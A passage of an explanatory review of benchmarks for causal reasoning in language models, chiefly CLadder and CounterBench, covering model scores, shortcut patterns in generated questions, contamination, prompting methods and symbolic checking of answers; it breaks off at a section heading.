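The husband makes the alarm more likely to ring by setting it, but his wife then usually doesn't set it herself, which makes it less likely to ring. (The direct and indirect effects don't quite add up to the total of 0.10, partly because of rounding and partly because the wife's action matters slightly more when her husband has done nothing.) A solver who confuses the total, direct and indirect effects can therefore get the sign wrong.

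The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is the average effect among those who actually had the treatment:

ETT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=1]

In the drug example, the drug raised recovery by ten points in both groups, so the effect on the treated would be 0.10, the same as the average treatment effect. If the drug instead raised recovery by twenty points among the severely ill, the average effect would be 0.15, but the effect on the treated would be 0.18, because 80% of the patients who took the drug were severely ill.

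*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effect of treatment on the treated as an interventional query. By definition it is counterfactual, since it asks how people who had the treatment would have fared without it. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) and Dai and colleagues both classify it as counterfactual. In some graphs, however, a solver can calculate it from observed probabilities, so a correct answer doesn't always require reasoning about noise terms.

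### Nonsense words and unlikely causes

Because a model may answer questions about familiar subjects from memory, CLadder includes versions of its stories in which memory is useless or misleading. The anti-commonsense version pairs familiar things that have no plausible connection, so in one story smoking might affect ice cream sales. The nonsense version uses invented words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) reproduces a question in which rixq affects zuph and zuph affects xevu. The probability of xevu is 48% without rixq and 36% with it, and the model must decide whether rixq negatively affects xevu through zuph. The correct answer is yes, because the only route from rixq to xevu runs through zuph and the total effect is −0.12.

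Shrestha and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 ordinary questions and on new anti-commonsense and nonsense versions of the same questions. Average accuracy was 77.3% on the ordinary questions, 75.9% on the anti-commonsense versions and 74.2% on the nonsense versions. Small models lost the most accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 64.9% on the ordinary questions to 53.8% on the nonsense versions. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better with nonsense words than without them.

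Yu and Zhou found a stronger dependence on names, but their test favoured guessing because it scored each model on the first word of its answer. When they replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X1 and X2, the average accuracy of five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fell from 72.0% to 61.3% on questions about the average treatment effect. These questions most resemble familiar claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The same change made almost no difference on CLadder's nonsense questions, presumably because they had no familiar names in the first place.

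Accuracy on association questions also stayed the same, which Yu and Zhou take as evidence that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. But the models scored only about 51% on those questions to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result for intervention questions is more convincing and extends to larger models. Nine open models with 70 to 671 billion parameters lost an average of 6.7 points on intervention questions, again when answering in one word. Shrestha and colleagues let their models write before answering, which may be why they found smaller losses.

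### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best record of progress comes from Clarke and colleagues, who gave the same questions to models released over about three years. They reran CLadder's generator to produce 9,866 new questions, so that no model could have memorised them. Most question types have 1,200 questions, but the generator could make only 960 different deterministic counterfactuals, 432 collider bias questions and 74 on backdoor adjustment.

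GPT-3.5-turbo scored 55.5%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%. Scores without reasoning then rose slowly, from 70.6% for GPT-4o in late 2024 to 75.6% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and to 81.4% for GPT-5.5 and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same series as Sol, scored only 66.7%, so newer models were not always better. With reasoning set to medium, GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and Sol scored 93.5%. Clarke and colleagues attribute such scores mainly to shortcuts in the generated questions.

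Accuracy in per cent by type of query was as follows, with "R" marking the runs with reasoning:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 R | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal probability | 49.4 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 98.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 53.0 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Explaining away | 40.4 | 72.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| Average treatment effect | 74.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
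| Backdoor adjustment | 40.5 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| Collider bias | 55.6 | 62.5 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 52.1 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| Effect on the treated | 63.9 | 74.3 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 55.3 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| Natural indirect effect | 55.4 | 63.9 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
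| All questions | 55.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 84.4 | 93.5 |

The order of difficulty doesn't follow the ladder of causation. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about the average treatment effect but only about 63% of those about marginal probability and correlation, which are a level lower. The ladder ranks questions by the information they require, and a question that needs more information can still need less arithmetic. In the alarm story, the average treatment effect is the difference between two conditional probabilities, and when a story states both, the solver only has to compare them.

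Dai and colleagues encountered the same problem while generating training data. Before they filtered their questions, 57.9% of those about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered with a calculation from a lower level. That figure applies to their generator, not to CLadder, but it shows how easily a program can produce questions that are much simpler than their causal wording suggests.

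### What writing out the reasoning adds

Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 points, more than the 10.4-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-4 without reasoning. It also raised GPT-5.2's score by 15.4 points, from 76.3% to 91.7%, and Sol's by 9.1 points.

Reasoning brings a large improvement on questions that require calculation. Shrestha and colleagues reprint a correlation question about the alarm, in which the probability that the husband sets it is 73%, the probability that he sets it and it rings is 40%, and the probability that he doesn't set it and it rings is 10%. The solver has to compare 0.40 ÷ 0.73 = 0.55 with 0.10 ÷ 0.27 = 0.37. The arithmetic is simple, but a model that answers immediately can't write down the two quotients first. With reasoning, Sol's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 93.2% on correlation questions and by 21 percentage points on deterministic counterfactuals,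 where the solver has to trace a change through several rules.

Reasoning models scored above 86% in two sets of tests from 2025. Shrestha and colleagues measured 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 86.8% for o3-mini across all three versions of their questions, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4o and 57.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The later version of *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which includes the 2025 models, reports 92.2% for o3-mini, 92% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89% for OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1. People scored 94.8% in the same comparison.

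GPT-4o's CLadder scores vary widely between studies. Shrestha and colleagues report 82.0%, Clarke and colleagues 70.6%, and Yu and colleagues 61%, or 69% when they asked it to reason step by step. Part of the spread is chance, because Yu and colleagues tested the model on only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way. The prompt probably matters too. Shrestha and colleagues asked only for a yes or no at the end, and GPT-4o often worked through a calculation first. Explicitly telling it to think step by step added just 1.2 points. CLadder scores for conventional models are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

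The same consideration may explain the mixed record of CausalCoT, a prompt introduced with CLadder that guides a model through six steps: extract the graph, identify the type of query, write the query in symbols, collect the probabilities, derive the formula and calculate the answer. Shrestha and colleagues cite the original result, in which CausalCoT raised GPT-4's score from 62.03% to 70.40%, but in their own test it lowered GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points. The instructions may have been less useful to GPT-4o because it was already writing out its work.

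Shrestha and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's incorrect answers and attributed 42 to misreading the question, 27 to using the wrong formula, 23 to relying on intuition instead of calculating, and 8 to copying the wrong numbers from the story. They then had GPT-4o write a short program for each question using DoWhy, a software library for causal inference, and gave it the result. Its overall score rose to 90.8%, and its score on ordinary counterfactual questions rose from 70.1% to 92.5%. The prompt also contained a worked example from each level of the ladder, so the software may not explain the whole gain. Still, much of GPT-4o's weakness on counterfactuals evidently lay in setting up and carrying out the calculation.

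Models that must answer immediately also perform poorly when a question is slightly revised. Xu and colleagues added a sentence to CLadder questions that changed one of the probabilities, for example by supposing that the alarm rings 25% of the time, instead of 8%, when neither spouse has set it. Solving the revised question only requires substituting the new number, but accuracy fell by roughly 20% even for the best model in each of the three families they compared. Their prompt allowed only a yes or no answer, so a conventional model could not write out the revised calculation.

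### Where errors remain

On Clarke and colleagues' question set, GPT-5.5 with reasoning makes about three quarters of its mistakes on the four counterfactual types, which make up 46% of the questions. Familiar names are no longer an obvious cause of errors, since the model scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on each part of the original dataset, including the nonsense and anti-commonsense parts.

Some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Dai and colleagues report that a substantial share of CLadder's questions are ambiguous or leave out conditions needed to answer them. Shrestha and colleagues reprint one in which a person takes either the stairs or the lift, which affects a penguin's mood and its chance of dying. Penguins are happier if the person takes the stairs, and happy penguins are more likely to die. The question is whether "my decision" negatively affects penguin survival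 through the penguin's mood. The answer is yes if the decision is to take the stairs and no if it is to take the lift, but the question doesn't specify which. CLadder's solution treats the lift as the decision but still gives the answer as yes, apparently because its template labels the outcome "survival" while its probabilities refer to death. A model that also took the lift as the decision and correctly answered no would be marked wrong.

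Flawed questions might also explain the scores on the effect of treatment on the treated. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Sol, all with reasoning, scored 88.6%, 88.6% and 88.3%. Three models making independent mistakes would be unlikely to score so similarly, so they may be disagreeing with the answer key on the same questions. They could just as well share a misunderstanding, and only comparing their answers question by question would show which explanation is right.

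Errors on collider bias questions are harder to excuse because these questions require no calculation. The graph has no arrow between the two causes, so the correct answer is always that neither affects the other, whatever correlation the story reports among the selected cases. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 rose from 56.9% to 94.5%, but GPT-5.2 reached only 58.6%, and Sol went from 73.1% to 69.7%, a change within the margin of error. These questions make up 4% of the set and about a fifth of Sol's mistakes with reasoning. Three other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, scored exactly 50.0%. A model would get that score by giving the same answer to "does X affect Y" and "does X not affect Y", assuming the set contains equal numbers of each.

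## Do high CLadder scores show causal reasoning?

Clarke and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst think that scores of around 94% on CLadder are poor evidence of causal reasoning. They argue that CLadder's generator leaves patterns in its questions, that many models have probably learned these patterns from published copies of the data, and that the patterns alone could produce the scores. Their experiments show convincingly that a solver can do well on CLadder without reasoning about causes. The experiments are weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do well this way, and some of the same data suggest that they don't.

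### Patterns that give the answer away

Many questions about the average treatment effect give the probability of an outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the chance of the outcome, or whether it would decrease it. A solver can answer by checking which number is larger and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". When Clarke and colleagues plotted the two numbers against each other, a line separated the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly. Some of these questions list as many as seven probabilities, but the first two are enough. Questions about the effect of treatment on the treated have a very similar pattern.

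If nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), so comparing two conditional probabilities is the correct solution. The comparison becomes a shortcut when the solver doesn't check the graph for a confounder. In the drug example, such a solver would compare 0.42 with 0.68 and wrongly conclude that the drug does harm. But if few CLadder questions make the comparison misleading, a high score can't show whether the solver checked.

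Collider bias questions, where neither cause ever affects the other, are even easier. The answer is no unless the question contains a "not".

The subject of a story can also be a clue to the answer. CLadder's original dataset has an "easy" part, in which causes change their effects in consistent directions across all 37 stories that use real words, and a "hard" part, in which the generator reverses these directions. A solver that recognises the story and knows which part it comes from can often predict the answer without using the numbers.

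To measure how accurately such patterns alone can predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that builds many decision trees and takes a vote among them. Each tree sorts questions by features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities in it, which of them was larger, and whether the text contained words such as "increase", "through" or "instead of". The forest had no representation of the causal graph. It averaged 86.8% accuracy over ten different splits of the 9,866 new questions, with nine tenths used for training and the rest for testing in each split. GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning, scored 84.4% on the same questions.

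Guessing gets 50% on CLadder, but a program with no knowledge of causes can get 87% if it is given enough examples, so a score well above 50% isn't enough to show causal reasoning. The patterns that make this possible are easy to miss. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Pacchiardi and colleagues that rated CLadder among the reasoning benchmarks least vulnerable to such shortcuts.

### Have the models seen CLadder before?

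The random forest learned from thousands of questions with their answers. A language model could have done the same during training, because CLadder published 41,748 sample questions in 2023. Copies have spread across public repositories, and more than 20 other studies have used the data. A model can't rely on memorised answers to new questions, but it could still have learned the patterns from the old ones.

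Clarke and colleagues tested how much exposure would help by fine-tuning four open models on the published questions. These models had probably seen little or no CLadder data, and initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions. After 2,000 examples all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 all four scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final answer, so the models never practised writing out a solution. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. Clarke and colleagues consider this a sign that the models were learning superficial patterns, because they would expect models of different sizes to improve at different rates.

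So exposure can raise a model's score to about the level of GPT-5.5 with reasoning, but there is much less evidence that it did. Clarke and colleagues show that accuracy rises with a model's release date, but later models have also improved in many other ways, including arithmetic. They also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted. This suggests that it had seen such questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the model's training data.

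Two of their results are hard to explain by exposure to the benchmark. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on the new questions as on the published ones, so any memorisation gave it no visible advantage. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost 18 points below Sol. If models of very different sizes learn the patterns equally fast, Luna should have learned them too, unless OpenAI trained it on different data.

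### Deleting the graph, the numbers and single words

Clarke and colleagues deleted the opening statement that nothing outside the story matters from CLadder questions, then the description of the graph, and finally both. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Strictly speaking, the questions could no longer be answered, because a hidden confounder might have changed the answer.

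A sensible reader could still answer many of these questions without the graph. The alarm question still gives the probability that the wife sets the alarm depending on what her husband does, and the probability that it rings depending on what both of them do. It is about the husband's influence apart from the effect "through wife". Anyone who understands mediation can reconstruct the arrows from this. The reader can also reasonably assume that no hidden factor interferes, since the format accepts only yes or no.

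The small loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about the models. CLadder usually supplies only the probabilities that the correct formula needs, so the descriptions of those probabilities hint at both the graph and the formula. A model could get the same score by working carefully from the graph or by ignoring it.

Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability in each question, or the second, or all of them. This made the correct answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%. They argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50%.

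That expectation is too low when only one number is missing. Suppose a question about a treatment gives the probability of recovery with the treatment as 0.86 but omits the probability without it. The missing number is more likely to be below 0.86 than above it, so the best guess is that the treatment helps. If each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other, a solver who guesses this way will be right 75% of the time.

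This no longer works when all the probabilities are missing. Some questions can still be answered, because collider bias and backdoor adjustment questions depend on the graph, and deterministic counterfactuals depend on fixed rules. But these types make up only 15% of the set, so a solver that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, whereas the models scored at least 61%.

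The models must therefore have been getting some answers from elsewhere, and the story is an obvious source. A model that knows people set alarms to make them ring can guess many of the answers about the alarm without using any numbers. Such guesses draw on causal knowledge, but CLadder was supposed to test formal causal inference.

A model might use this knowledge only when it has nothing better. The easy and hard parts of the original dataset can test this because their effects run in opposite directions. A model that relied on the usual direction of the effect in each story would do well on one part and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy part and 94.5% on the hard part, so it was evidently using the numbers when it had them.

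In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues ran several marginal probability questions 100 times each on GPT-5.2, then removed one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and ran each altered version another 100 times. The model always answered one question correctly in its original form, but was almost always wrong when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different names, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

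If a model calculated the answer, the word "hard" would not affect it. However, these results appear to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The questions require a weighted average, which a model that answers immediately can only estimate, and a change in wording may move its estimate across 50%. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of these questions right without reasoning and 99.1% with it. The experiment is a good reason to distrust immediate answers, but at 99.1% accuracy, the same instability could affect few answers when the model reasons first.

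### The transfer to CounterBench

If models can reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no counterfactual questions about invented words, and Clarke and colleagues tested models on them. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it, and Sol scored 49.3% and 52.1%. Half of the correct answers are yes, so all four scores are at chance level. With reasoning, both models score above 93% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type most like the questions in CounterBench.

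The prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, may be part of the explanation. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt, it scored 52.8%, close to the 52.2% that Clarke and colleagues found. With a prompt that took it through the problem in stages, it scored 89.4%. A conventional model can therefore score near 50% even when it has considerable ability.

This doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.5 and Sol with reasoning, since they can work through a problem before giving their one-word answer. They may have given the same answer to almost every question, which would produce a score of about 50%. Chen and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini do this on four of their five question types. Or the models may have interpreted the questions in a way that doesn't match the answer key. They did not have the practice examples and reasoning guidelines given beforehand to the two doctoral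 students who averaged 97.75% on a sample of CounterBench. Counting the yes and no answers or reading the models' reasoning could help decide between these explanations. If neither is right, the result would be strong evidence that the models' ability is specific to CLadder.

The simpler systems did better on CounterBench. The random forest scored 79.1%, and the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, up from about 50%. This weakens the case that frontier models owe their CLadder scores to exposure, because if they had learned the same patterns as the fine-tuned models, they should have shown some of the same benefit on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models don't seem to use the combination of features that the forest and the fine-tuned models rely on.

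The forest's score of 79.1% on CounterBench suggests that this benchmark also has shortcuts. Its questions contain no probabilities, so the forest could use little besides length and the presence of certain words.

### Do the models use the same shortcuts as the forest?

The existence of a shortcut doesn't show that a particular model uses it. One way to find out is to compare where the forest and the model make their mistakes. If GPT-5.5 used the forest's patterns, it should do best on the types of question where the forest does best. The figures are accuracy in per cent, with GPT-5.5 using reasoning:

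| | Random forest | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 88.6 |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Marginal probability | 93.8 | 98.9 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 93.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 94.0 |

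GPT-5.5's results by question type match the forest's poorly. The effect of treatment on the treated is the forest's second-best type and GPT-5.5's worst. A model that only compared the first two probabilities would get nearly all of these questions right, so GPT-5.5 must often be doing something else. As noted earlier, some of its answers may be marked wrong because they disagree with a faulty answer key. This would not lower the forest's score, because the forest learned from the key and would reproduce any systematic errors in it.

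The shortcut for collider bias questions is very simple, and the forest got every one of them right. Sol with reasoning got only 69.7% right, so it either had not learned the shortcut or was not applying it.

Deterministic counterfactuals show the opposite pattern. The forest scored at chance, as did a second forest (51.7%) that received the probabilities and a numerical summary of the whole text from BERT, a small language model. GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. Neither forest could answer these questions by counting words or comparing numbers instead of tracing a change through the rules.

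The models may still use some shortcuts. The fine-tuned models outscored the forest while answering immediately, so they had learned something that the forest's features do not capture, and it may not have been causal reasoning. The forest and GPT-5.5 both score above 92% on average treatment effects, marginal probabilities and explaining away, so accuracy on these question types is almost useless for telling a shortcut from a proper solution.

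The effect of turning on reasoning is better evidence. It doesn't change what a model saw in training, yet it raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 points overall and by 24 points each on correlation and deterministic counterfactuals. A model that had learned the forest's patterns from published questions could apply them in an immediate answer, so the large gain from reasoning suggests that the model was working out at least some of its answers.

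A model that scores well on CLadder might be following a method it learned from CLadder itself, such as the six steps of CausalCoT. If it applies the method correctly to new problems, it is still reasoning, just as a student who learned from worked examples would be. It is harder to know what that reasoning consists of, because a CLadder question usually supplies the probabilities needed to answer it. A model may therefore be good at combining probabilities without being able to tell from a graph which ones to combine.

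### Revising the questions

Xu and colleagues looked for shortcuts by changing the questions. Their system, RE-IMAGINE, translates a CLadder question into a short Python program, alters the program and runs it to get the new correct answer. They left out collider bias and backdoor adjustment. For the 8,365 questions that remained, the programs disagreed with CLadder on the value of the requested quantity in only 60 cases, which the researchers removed. CLadder's arithmetic therefore seems reliable, and any large group of wrong answers in the key is more likely to come from the wording, as with the penguins. (The check would miss an error in the formulas themselves, because the translation relied on CLadder's own inference engine.)

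The roughly 20% drop mentioned earlier came when an added sentence replaced one of the probabilities. A model that used only the first few numbers would miss that sentence, but a model that had to answer immediately could also lose track of the substitution.

A correct answer also doesn't always show that the model used the new information. In the revised alarm question, the chance that the alarm rings when neither spouse has set it rises from 8% to 25%. The direct effect falls from 0.32 to 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.25) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.28, which is still positive, so the answer is still yes. Even if the chance were 100%, the effect would be 0.08. Since no revision of this number can change the answer, a model would score just as well without using the new sentence.

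Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, even though the models did write out their steps there. Models did worse on revised problems that took three steps than on original problems that took seven, so the extra arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The models must have had trouble with the revision itself. Because the same trouble appears in ordinary mathematics, the CLadder result is weak evidence about causal reasoning in particular. It also concerns older models; the newest OpenAI model in the study was a preview of o1 from September 2024.

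### Checking the formula instead of the answer

A yes-or-no answer shows very little about how a model reached it. In *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a formal expression for the quantity in the question, which is harder to guess. For a question about the husband's effect on the alarm, a model might write P(alarm | do(husband)).

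Grading such expressions is tricky because the same quantity can have several correct forms. In the alarm story, P(alarm | do(husband)) and P(alarm | husband) are equal, but a grader that compares text would mark one of them wrong. To address this, He and colleagues built DoVerifier, which uses do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. One rule removes an irrelevant observation, another removes an intervention that has no effect on the outcome, and the third replaces an intervention with an observation when the other variables in the expression block every back-door path.

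The program searches for a chain of fewer than 20 valid steps from the expected expression to the model's. If it finds one, the model's expression is correct. On more than 10,000 artificial pairs of equivalent expressions, it made no mistakes. He and colleagues then graded four small models on CLadder in three ways. The figures are the percentage of expressions that each method accepted:

| | Exact text match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
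|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Exact matching marked more than a third of Mistral's correct expressions as wrong. Most of the answers accepted only by DoVerifier contained an intervention where CLadder's expected expression had an observation, but the two expressions were equivalent given the causal graph.

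These results contrast with those of Clarke and colleagues, who found that a model can score high without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 55.7% on their yes-or-no questions, yet in this test it wrote an acceptable expression 90% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable because the questions and prompts differed. Still, the gap suggests that a small model can often identify the quantity it needs but fail to calculate it. If so, a low CLadder score underestimates how well the model handles the causal part of the problem.

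Two limitations of DoVerifier make the 90% less impressive. It cannot express counterfactual quantities such as the natural direct effect, so it cannot check the top level of the ladder. Also, the graph it uses can come from the model's own answer. Suppose a model working on the drug example left out the arrow from severity to treatment. In that graph, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equivalent, so DoVerifier would accept either, although the true values for patients who take the drug are 0.42 and 0.60.

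In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) check more of the solution. Their program, CALVER, requires a model to state its graph, its reading of the question, its strategy, a record of the derivation, the computed result and the final answer in separate slots. For a backdoor question, CALVER tests whether the variables the model chose to adjust for block the backdoor paths.

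Vaidya and colleagues use these checks to pick the best of eight attempts at a question. On 126 questions from CLEAR, a benchmark of problems about causal graphs, CALVER picked a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for choosing the most common answer. In a part of the set they audited, 11 of CALVER's 21 valid choices differed from the answer listed in the benchmark. They warn that when the model has to build the graph itself, a single missing confounding arrow can reverse the result even if nearly all the other arrows are right.

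The same kind of check, applied to CLadder with the true graph, could distinguish a model that adjusts for the right variable from one that compares the first two numbers. It would be most useful for frontier models, because their final answers are now too accurate to reveal much about how they reached them.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

CLadder scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning in models that answer immediately. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score below the random forest in this mode, and small changes in wording can reverse an answer. Exposure to published questions could also account for much of the improvement since 2023. Comparing models from different years is especially risky because later models have had more opportunity to learn the patterns in the questions.

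The scores are more trustworthy with reasoning turned on. The models do well where the forest fails and sometimes fail where it succeeds, which would be unlikely if they relied on the same patterns. The most likely explanation is that they usually do the calculation. CLadder's results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that the best models of 2026 can work out the consequences of a small causal model when a question supplies the numbers they need. It remains unclear how well they can choose a method from the graph.

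Clarke and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should use data from real systems or keep their generators secret. If a benchmark does neither, they suggest comparing language models with a simple program trained on the public data. Secrecy would prevent models from learning the patterns in advance, but it would not make the correct answers depend on the graph. That requires pairs of questions with the same numbers and different graphs. The drug table with its two opposite stories is such a pair, and a model that ignores the arrows must get one of the two questions wrong.

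## How well do language models answer counterfactual questions?

GPT-5.5 makes most of its CLadder mistakes on counterfactual questions. On CounterBench, which consists entirely of such questions, it scored about 50% in one study and 84% in another, so its results there are hard to interpret.

### Working out what would have happened

Suppose a plant's growth in a month, in centimetres, follows the equation Y = 2X + U. X is 1 if the gardener fertilises the plant and 0 if not, and U is the growth due to everything else, such as soil and light. One plant got fertiliser and grew 5 centimetres. Working out how much it would have grown without fertiliser takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

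1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Change the cause. Set X to 0 and leave U at 3.
3. Recompute the outcome. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3, so the plant would have grown 3 centimetres.

Predicting the effect of an intervention takes only the last two steps. If unfertilised plants grow 6 centimetres on average, then 6 centimetres is a sensible forecast for a plant picked at random, but a bad one for this plant, which grew only 5 centimetres even with fertiliser and must have had worse soil or light than most.

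The solver also needs to know more than the average effect. If an experiment shows that fertiliser adds 2 centimetres on average, it may have added 2 to every plant, or 4 to half of them and nothing to the rest. In the second case, this plant would have grown either 1 centimetre or 5 without fertiliser. The two equations in the drug example differed in the same way. The patient's recovery only narrowed U down to a range, so the answer there was a probability.

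### What benchmarks call counterfactual

Researchers use "counterfactual" for several kinds of task, and some don't require these steps. In formal questions, such as those in CounterBench and the counterfactual part of CLadder, the benchmark describes a causal model and a program computes the correct answer.

Everyday "what if" questions don't state a causal model, so the solver has to supply one. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widely used. Nobody knows the right answer, so Wang and colleagues graded the explanation. *IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues) uses much narrower factual questions with an "if" clause that contradicts the facts. A question of this type might ask which river would run through the French capital if the capital were Bordeaux. The solver mainly has to look up the right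 fact, and the six recent models that Wang and colleagues tested on IfQA gave the expected answer 90% to 93% of the time.

A third kind of task changes the facts or rules and checks whether the model's answers follow the change. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), for example, asks a model the same questions with an original database and with an altered one. The model has to rely on the table rather than its memory, but the questions need not involve causes.

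"Counterfactual" can also refer to something the model writes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which six models had to change the correct answer to a medical case by editing the case as little as possible. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. The most common failure, with 385 cases, was an edit that did not change the correct answer. In another 175, the model changed the answer but rewrote too much of the case. MedGemma, a model Google trained for medicine, succeeded in more than 60% of its attempts, and the other five in fewer than 20%. This task is closer to searching for a cause than to tracing the effects of one, so its scores are not comparable with those on CounterBench.

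### How CounterBench works

Chen and colleagues generated CounterBench's 1,200 questions from causal models with no element of chance. A typical question states that X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur "if not X instead of X". In the actual questions, invented words such as "Ziklo" replace the letters. Each question involves between five and nine events, and there are five types:

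- **Basic:** one event changes.
- **Joint:** two events change at once.
- **Nested:** one event changes, and the question then supposes a further change.
- **Conditional:** one event changes, and the question reports that another one occurred.
- **Backdoor:** one event changes, and a confounder influences both that event and a later one.

In the examples that Chen and colleagues give, the first three types don't require abduction. The stated rules and the changed events determine everything else, so a solver who can predict the effects of an intervention can answer them. In the conditional type, the solver has to carry an observed event over into the imagined case. In the backdoor type, the solver has to infer that X's cause occurred because X did, then keep that cause in place after removing X.

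Chen and colleagues tested ten conventional models, ranging from two versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With an ordinary prompt, eight scored between 49.6% and 52.8%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 39.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 68.0%. With CausalCoT, the six-step prompt from the CLadder study, six of the ten models gained at least seven percentage points, and GPT-4o rose from 52.8% to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that CausalCoT brought little improvement for most models.

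When models using CausalCoT got a question wrong, 86% of the errors came from working out the consequences incorrectly, after the model had correctly identified the causal relations. Chen and colleagues designed a prompt called CoIn to address this. The model extracts the graph and the known facts, performs the three steps described above, and then goes back over its chain of inferences to check for contradictions. With CoIn, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89.9%, almost 19 points more than with CausalCoT. Accuracy by type, in per cent, was:

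| | GPT-4o, CausalCoT | DeepSeek-V3, CausalCoT | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CausalCoT | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80.4 | 80.8 | 72.4 | 98.4 |
| Joint | 80.8 | 76.4 | 72.4 | 90.0 |
| Nested | 81.6 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 94.0 |
| Conditional | 72.4 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 89.6 |
| Backdoor | 60.5 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
| All questions | 75.8 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 89.9 |

All four columns have their lowest scores on the two types that require information from the actual case, and backdoor questions are by far the hardest. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since there are only 200 or 250 questions of each type. But the gap on backdoor questions is large, and suggests that these models were better at tracing the effects of a change than at working out what the change should not affect. The weaker models don't show this pattern.

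### Why scores near 50% are hard to read

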